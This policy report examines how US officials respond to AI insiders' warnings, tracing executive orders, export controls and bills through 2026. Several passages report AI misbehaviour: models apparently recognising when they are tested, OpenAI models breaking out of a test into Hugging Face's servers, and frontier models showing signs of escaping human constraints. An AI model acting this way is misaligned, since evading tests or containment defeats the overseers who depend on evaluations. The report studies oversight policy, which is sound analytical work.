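# How rivalry with China, industry lobbying and party politics shape the US government's response to AI insiders' warnings

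## Insider warnings and the responses open to a government

An insider warning is a public or official statement by a current or former employee of an AI company that the company's work is dangerous. The starkest warning is that colleagues are building a system they will not be able to control. Officials in Washington can ignore the statement, ask the company for promises, demand information, tighten security, hold back a product or stop the work. This report is about which of these responses the US government tends to choose, and why.

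Such warnings have become fairly common. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements at leading AI companies between 2023 and September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees across the industry had signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence when they are new.

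### Three claims that one warning can contain

A warning can contain a capability claim (the system is powerful, or soon will be), a control claim (nobody can reliably steer it) and a conduct claim (the company is cutting corners). Any one of these can be true without the others.

The exchange around Coxon's resignation shows that an insider can make a claim about capability, control or conduct without making the others. The capability claim, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summarised it, was that the technology keeps improving faster than its makers thought possible and will soon be able to improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), made a control claim when he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human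 ability. He declined to make the conduct claim, writing in the same sentence that Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon was less forgiving. The phrase in the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) is about conduct, since gambling is a choice.

Officials would need different evidence for each claim. Testers can check much of a capability claim by seeing whether the model can do a hard task. A control claim is harder to test, because it concerns how the model behaves when nobody is checking. Coxon told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now "know when they're being tested", and if he is right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Conduct claims are the most ordinary of the three, and an investigator with a subpoena could settle many of them from emails and internal test results, but that would not establish whether anyone can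 steer the model.

The claims also support different remedies. If a system is powerful but its makers can control it, the main worry is who else gets hold of it, and better security against theft is a sensible response. Some people think building the next system faster than a rival is another. If the makers cannot control the system, preventing theft does not solve that problem. If the problem is a careless company, audits and legal liability might, at least in principle, be enough to let a more careful company build the same system.

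None of this specifies what the insider wants officials to do. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's post left out the essential question of what anyone should do in response. The July letter did contain a request, but "support tools for pacing" is vague.

### Six responses, in order of how much they limit development

| Response | What it is | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
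| Dismissal | Officials take no action on the warning | Any official, agency or committee, simply by doing nothing |
| Voluntary commitments | Promises by companies that carry no legal penalty if broken | Nobody; the White House can broker them |
| Disclosure and testing rules | Duties to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit models for evaluation | Congress; state legislatures, unless federal law overrides them |
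| Security measures | Steps that control who can obtain or use a model, its weights or its chips, or that strengthen defences, without limiting training | The president, over federal agencies; the Commerce Department, over exports; Congress |
| Release restrictions | Orders or rules that delay, narrow or block the use of a finished model | Congress; the Commerce Department, on disputed authority; the White House, by informal pressure |
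| Halt on training | A binding stop, for a time or until conditions are met, to training models above some level of capability or computing power | Congress, or an agency to which Congress gives the power |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. The table ranks the responses only by how much they limit development. A security measure can cost a company far more than a disclosure rule, and governments do not have to adopt the responses in order.

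Dismissals are easy to undercount because they leave little trace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the White House spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. It changed its tone after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cyberattacks.

The clearest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House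 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In December each company agreed to hire its auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

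Unlike promises, disclosure and testing rules are legally binding. So far, most American examples have come from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, but also that the federal government was actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier models. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with Lawfare why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require such vetting.

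The president has much firmer authority over security measures. The same order directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a president can give his own departments such instructions. Outside government, the Commerce Department administers export controls under a 2018 statute. It can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a given export on receipt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) describes Commerce using these letters fairly regularly against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

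The government can sometimes get a company to restrict a release without a legal order. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that on 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited set of government-vetted users.

A halt on training has so far been demanded but not imposed. Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). At least some members of Congress think its powers extend to training. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in 2026, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI as a matter of interstate and foreign commerce.

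### Two cases that test the boundaries

Whether a mandatory test is a testing rule or a release restriction depends on whether the agency that runs it can block release. One proposed framework would require every frontier model to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that CAISI cannot block deployment under this framework, and that a developer may release its model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline. The framework is therefore a testing rule, but the same test would become a release restriction if CAISI had a veto, because a company could not sell a model that failed.

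*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government a veto over dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model comes out. A revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards but keeps the veto.

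The third bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is harder to classify. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and CAISI could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. A company that reached its limit would have to wait, so the limit would act as a halt for that company. The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of its other provisions would take 18 months to start. Such an order would count as a halt on training only if it stopped a training run rather than the release of an existing model.

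The reverse problem is a test that is voluntary on paper but compulsory in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's framework for vetting models voluntary "in name only", and others share this view. The claim is difficult to check because the White House declined to publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders. If a company reasonably believes it cannot release a model without the government's approval, it faces a release restriction. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that at least one company believed this.

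The second hard case is the Commerce Department's export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two finished models worldwide for 18 days. The order was formally a security measure, because it required a licence for access by foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so in effect the order was a severe release restriction.

The letter covered sending the two named models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* It did not halt training, because an American engineer training a new model in an American data centre does neither. But the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on weights alone could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried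 the government. A long order of this kind might therefore slow training by reducing staff and, presumably, revenue.

Anthropic's own complaint made the same distinction. In a statement quoted by the privacy association IAPP, the company said that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Companies could still train models and keep them in-house. This is a serious gap for anyone persuaded by the control claim, because a model can escape its makers' control during testing, before there is any release to restrict.

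The case also shows how broadly the executive branch has to read its existing powers. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face, but thinks export law fits model weights best and ordinary remote use much less well. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical. A user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The president's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services but exempt "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers. So officials lack clear authority to require a test and have to argue that they have the authority to restrict a release. A compulsory halt on training seems very likely to need a new statute, whereas the executive branch can order several security measures without one.

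### How a warning passes through filters

How officials respond to a warning depends on what they want to do as well as on what the law allows. A filter is an influence on which parts of a warning officials notice, believe or act on. Accounts of American AI policy often describe three filters. Race framing presents AI policy as a contest with China, in which any delay counts as a loss. Industry lobbying is companies' effort to shape what officials know and prefer. Party loyalty inclines officials to back their own party's position and distrust the other's.

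An insider's warning can reach a large audience without officials taking in all of it. Coxon's post had drawn over 150 million views within two days, by Forlini's count. But an official who thinks in terms of a race with China has every reason to notice that a system is powerful, and less reason to dwell on whether anyone can control it. Lobbyists with access to officials can give them a calmer account of the same system before or after the insider speaks. Party loyalty could affect whose calls an office returns. Insiders may also soften their warnings before the government is involved. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private.

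It is harder to persuade officials that a warning is true. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour them as incumbents. The industry's interests can therefore discredit an insider even without lobbying, because officials may suspect a sales pitch. Axios urged members of Congress to take the researchers seriously, but conceded that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Rivalry with China gives officials another reason for doubt if a call to slow down sounds as though it would help Beijing. Partisanship can make officials either less or more willing to believe a warning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order against Anthropic, a company the Pentagon had already blacklisted. An official with that view might dismiss an Anthropic employee's warning, or might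 readily believe the worst about Anthropic's products.

The last stage, the choice of response, is the best documented because reporters followed the changes to drafts of Executive Order 14409. Trump postponed an earlier signing over concern that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, a plain example of race framing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models, and the signed version for about a month. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, who had already left his role as a White House AI adviser, secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pressed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing.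 Party politics appears in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which pairs the goal of American "dominance" with an attack on Joe Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

A company would lobby for a shorter testing window, a China hawk might want one, and a president who had campaigned against his predecessor's rules would sign one anyway. A single event like this cannot show which filter shaped the decision. Cases where officials act against what a filter favors are more useful. In June 2026 the administration narrowed the release of one company's models and forced another's offline. The companies objected, and RANE warned that the moves could hand Chinese rivals a victory. So neither lobbying nor race framing decides everything. The presence of a filter also does not prove bad faith, since an official may weigh the argument about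 China carefully and find it sound.

### Predicting a response and recommending one

Whether officials are more likely to respond to an insider's warning with security measures than with a halt on training is a separate question from whether they should halt training. Many people could expect officials not to halt training and still think they should.

Predictions and recommendations have to be judged differently. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's prediction, made when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, that the voluntary programme would turn out to be involuntary licensing. Events could have refuted that prediction, but within the month they supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter that cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and urged the Senate to pass mandatory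 safety standards. If the Senate ignores the letter, that will not show whether the recommendation was right.

The export order resembled an insider's recommendation, but it would be a mistake to count it as officials taking his advice. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should have power to block the deployment of a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky. The government then blocked two of his company's models. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and Rozenshtein describes the order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts.

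Testing a prediction about warnings also requires showing that the warning made a difference. Bullock traces the White House's change of tone to the announcement of a product, Mythos, five months before Coxon resigned. Security measures that follow a warning may have been coming anyway.

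## How US policy turned from safety rules to speed, 2025 to mid-2026

By the time Coxon resigned in September 2026, the Trump administration had been making AI policy for twenty months, mostly through executive orders, which are a president's instructions to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on these orders, and a later president can cancel them with a signature. The turn from safety rules to speed began when Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI.

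### Clearing away Biden's order

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a broad range of safety, security and civil-rights requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a list of 78 orders and memoranda. The document contains no reason specific to AI, though Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI rules. At this stage, the change in policy looks more like one party undoing the other's work than a judgement about how dangerous AI is.

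Even so, one piece of security policy stayed in place. Biden's order had amended an older declaration of national emergency over malicious hacking, and in March Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that the emergency remained in effect.

Trump replaced Biden's order three days after revoking it. In the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. Trump instructed his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime.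 The OECD (2026) lists the new order as having revoked all actions under Biden's order, which is too strong, since Trump ordered a review. But its description of a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risk seems right.

While companies had to report test results to the federal government, an employee could tell officials that a report was false or incomplete, and the officials could check. After the requirement ended, insiders had no such federal report to contradict.

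### The case for speed

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's reasons for the change at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", he said, in a line that heads The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. According to Factba.se's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also wanted AI to be free of ideological bias, and predicted that it would make workers more productive and never replace them.

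*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic account, quotes Vance acknowledging that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". But the United States did not join the summit's closing statement, which more than 60 nations signed (Associated Press, 2025). Vance's speech is a fair example of accelerationist policy, which treats faster AI development as the goal and safety rules mainly as obstacles.

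Vance also argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, made a similar argument against Anthropic in an October 2025 post on X. He accused the company of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit itself. The accusation applies more to a company's policy staff than to an employee who resigns and calls his employer reckless, but an official in a hurry may not distinguish between them.

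The race framing is plainest in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July. Sacks signed its introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They described "a race to achieve global dominance" and compared it with the space race. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* lists Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, as the main drafter. It also records that the plan was launched at "Winning the AI Race", an event co-hosted by the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-presents.

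The plan recommended more than 90 actions but changed no law by itself. Several of the actions would cut back oversight. For example, the plan recommended that the budget office have agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, to see whether any unduly burdened AI innovation.

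The same document says that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which is close to the insiders' control claim. It proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling models under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Coxon and his colleagues treat the same ignorance as grounds for alarm about the whole enterprise. The administration had therefore noticed the problem well before September 2026, and had already decided that it was a research problem standing in the way of adoption.

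### Congress and the states

Trump could cancel Biden's order on his own, but not state laws. The administration needed Congress to vote for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed with him on a five-year version, then abandoned it and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

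The vote shows that Republican control of Congress and strong industry support were not enough to abolish state AI rules, at least when those rules protected constituents whom senators could picture. It does not show that 99 senators wanted safety rules for frontier models. Once the ban had clearly lost, senators who had supported it had little reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. Blackburn's main objections concerned children, musicians whose voices AI can copy, and conservatives' treatment online, not warnings that AI might escape control.

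A second attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws, tied to the annual defence bill, failed shortly before Trump issued an executive order on 11 December. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, places the order in the context of that failure and California's passage that autumn of SB 53, a law on frontier AI. The July plan had told federal officials not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but in December Trump attacked "excessive State regulation" and described a race "with adversaries for supremacy".

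An executive order cannot override a state law directly, so Trump used indirect means, which the White House text sets out one by one:

- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other agencies had to consider making their own grants depend on a state's not having, or not enforcing, such laws.
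- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Trump also asked for a draft preemption statute. Reflecting the lesson of July, the draft could not override state laws on child safety. Laws about catastrophic risk had no such exemption, although officials could add further topics. Trump gave Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, a role in every one of these sections, as either consultant or co-author.

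The results by the following summer were modest. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Members of both parties had released a draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. Meanwhile, states such as New York and California had kept passing laws about frontier models.

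### The parts that stayed or grew

Federal testing of models is compatible with a policy of speed, and it continued throughout the turn. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to CAISI before June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The administration had renamed the centre, previously the AI Safety Institute, and the Action Plan gave it the added tasks of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and looking for hidden "backdoors" in foreign models. The plan's rationale was that American models are ahead, so a danger found in one shows what an adversary will soon have.

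To tighten export controls on chips, America's AI Action Plan recommended chips whose location officials could verify, closer tracking of chips diverted through third countries, and new controls on components of chip-making machines. It also called for allies to match American controls and suggested tariffs against those that did not. Trump kept the controls but made a sizeable exception in December 2025, when he announced that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

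The largest growth came in June 2026, two months after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had changed the White House's tone. Some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump postponed signing the executive order, originally planned for 21 May, after calls from technology leaders and Sacks. Fear of compulsory licensing cannot fully explain the delay, because Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found that the May draft already ruled it out.

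The order Trump did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computers. It gave federal agencies 30 days to prioritise defending their own systems. It also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and required prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

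Under the section on frontier models, several agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public release may come even later.

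In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Daily, Halse and colleagues at King & Spalding (2026) call the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, which understates what CAISI was already doing. The order did give testing the backing of the White House and the intelligence agencies. But its threshold measures only how good a model is at cyberattacks, so a model that was impossible to control but poor at hacking would not qualify.

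### The unpublished framework of summer 2026

Trump gave officials 60 days to put the voluntary part of the order into practice. By early July they were negotiating release standards with companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Late that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed three open questions: how the review would run, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

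The framework met its 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials announced this on 3 August but did not give the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, by the Chinese business reporter Gao (2026), gives the fullest account of what companies saw. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the text with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The framework covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Trump's advisers told the companies that they would not, for now, ask for tests of models that anyone can download. Participants were still discussing whether they needed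 another meeting, even though the framework had been announced as finished a day earlier.

The summer framework was voluntary and partly classified, and it gave the government an early look at closed models with strong hacking abilities. It had no known requirement that companies fix the problems found in testing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies nonetheless could not refuse once the White House saw a national-security risk. Gao writes that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers in June, government officials approved access case by case.

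### Where an insider could take a warning in August 2026

That August, the White House had not put any single office or official in charge of AI oversight, according to Gao. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the lead, so an employee who wanted to warn the government would first have had to work out whom to contact. Neither the Action Plan nor any of Trump's AI orders created a channel for warnings from company staff. Two of those documents mention insiders as a security risk. The Action Plan lists "insider threats" among the dangers from which companies should protect their technology, and the June order requires protection against "insider-risk" when companies share models with the government.

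Several offices could still have listened, with very different powers.

| Office | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Test models that companies submit | Could not compel a test or block a release |
| National Security Agency | Test hacking ability and designate "covered frontier models" | Designation put no legal duty on the developer |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Require licences for exports of chips and, on disputed authority, for foreigners' access to models | No clear power over training by Americans at home |
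| Office of the National Cyber Director | Convene companies and coordinate agencies | Could not give companies orders |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Order civilian agencies to secure their systems | Could not give AI developers such orders |
| Justice Department | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Needed a crime, and building a risky model is not one in itself |
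| Federal Trade Commission | Demand documents and pursue companies that deceive customers | Polices deception, not danger as such |
| Congressional committees | Hold hearings and subpoena witnesses | Could not restrict a company without a new law |

The Bureau of Industry and Security had by far the strongest tool, as it showed in June when it sent the letter that took two Anthropic models offline. If an insider had reported that a model could break into banks, or that foreign spies could steal its weights, officials would have had the tests, staff and legal powers to address the problem.

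Insiders with a claim about a company's conduct had a few places to take it. If the company had lied to customers about its safety work, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate, although the Action Plan's review of older cases was discouraging. If it had lied to investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate, and that agency pays whistleblowers whose tips lead to large penalties. Congress was a weaker prospect because the Republican majority controlled the subpoenas. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House just before the August meeting, but as members of the minority they could not compel an answer. They asked how the White House judged models and why it had restricted Anthropic's exports, and they called for transparent rules in place of shifting instructions.

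The government was least able to act on the control claim. CAISI had scientists who could understand it and could have asked the company for access to the model, but it had no power to do more if the company refused or the test results were worrying. Officials with enforcement powers could have used them only if they described the danger as a cyberattack, an export or a fraud.

Insiders also had to consider the risk of retaliation. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had introduced a bill to bar retaliation against AI employees who report dangers, presumably because he thought existing law left a gap. California's SB 53 offered some protection by barring frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, including to a federal authority. But Trump had told his attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state AI laws of this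 general kind.

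## The view that slowing down would give China the lead

When reporters in Ireland asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he also expected winning to help with the technology's risks. The next day he wrote of opposition to AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). After dinner with Anthropic's Dario Amodei later that month, he still argued that strict rules could let China overtake the United States, according to Kitson (2026) in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*.

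House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that most frontier developers use. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", citing China's cheaper energy and lighter rules. Nvidia soon softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds" behind. In September 2026 Huang called the risks of AI overblown, and he and Trump agreed in a phone call during a podcast recording that there was too much alarmism. Huang has a financial interest in the debate because a halt to AI development would cut demand for Nvidia's chips, but he could still be right.

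The argument that these men share has four premises:

1. A binding halt on training would slow the United States.
2. China would not stop.
3. China would therefore take the lead before the halt ended.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the halt was meant to reduce.

None of the three argued for the last premise directly. They said the danger was overstated, and if it is, a Chinese lead could be worse without being very bad. Someone who takes Coxon's warning seriously has to weigh that danger against the harm of a Chinese lead.

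### What a halt would cost the United States

A halt would slow American companies at the frontier, but it is less clear by how much. During the halt, they could still sell their existing models, train smaller ones, buy chips and work out better training methods. They would then resume from a stronger position, so a six-month halt might set them back by less than six months. But investors might leave, researchers might take jobs abroad, and a halt written into law could outlast its purpose.

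Johnson was content to let companies decide whether to slow down, but if slowing down gives China the lead, it does so whether companies or Congress make the decision. He could reply that a company can reverse its decision in an afternoon when a Chinese rival gets close, while Congress needs a vote. That is a good objection to an open-ended halt, but a much weaker one to a halt that has a fixed end date or lapses when a foreign model reaches a set score.

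### What Chinese authorities say, and whether they would stop

Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan (2026) pointed out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. Published Chinese statements express more concern than Trump's version, but they contain no offer to stop either.

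The most striking is an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), which appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself. This is very close to what Coxon and his colleagues say, but it is one sentence in a long list of risks that also includes deepfakes, attacks on water systems and autonomous weapons. Qing also complained about countries that repeatedly impose export controls, without naming the United States.

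Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays his judgement but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing did not call for slowing down.

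A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Qiushi, 2026), recommends that governments draw red lines and keep AI under human control, while leaving industry "reasonable" room to experiment. Since rival blocs will not agree on everything soon, it proposes that they begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A joint halt on frontier training is among the most sensitive subjects, so under this plan it would come near the end.

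An earlier article on the same website is more explicit. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) is about who should take the blame for AI that may escape control. In July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan treated the break-in as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety, but wrote that the right response was to speed up regulation while development continued, never to refuse to develop AI.

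The government's plans follow the same pattern. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026), a report on his press conference, adds that companies will have to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and flaws. Wang also promised transition periods, help with compliance costs, and "sandboxes" where firms can experiment under supervision. At the same event another official described "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies. For now these are mostly intentions, since China still had no single national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) appeared on 4 November.

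Chinese companies show even less sign of stopping. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Beijing warns in its safety framework that AI may begin to accelerate its own development (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). China's authorities are therefore worried about loss of control, but there is no evidence that they would unilaterally stop the training of frontier models.

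That only partly supports the premise. Trump and Johnson's argument depends on China continuing to develop AI whatever the United States does, and nobody has tested what China would do if Washington offered to stop if Beijing did too. Chinese officials reading American documents would likewise conclude that the United States will continue whatever China does, since the White House admitted in its 2025 plan that engineers do not understand how frontier models work and recommended building them faster.

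At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". China's short account of that meeting gives little detail. An agreement to halt would go much further than an incident channel, but would probably need something like one in place first.

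### How far behind China is

One of the smallest recent estimates puts the gap at about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337 on the index used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

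The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no open-weight model with a higher score had come out, so any single measurement of the lag depends a good deal on its date. On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader at its October launch, according to figures in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

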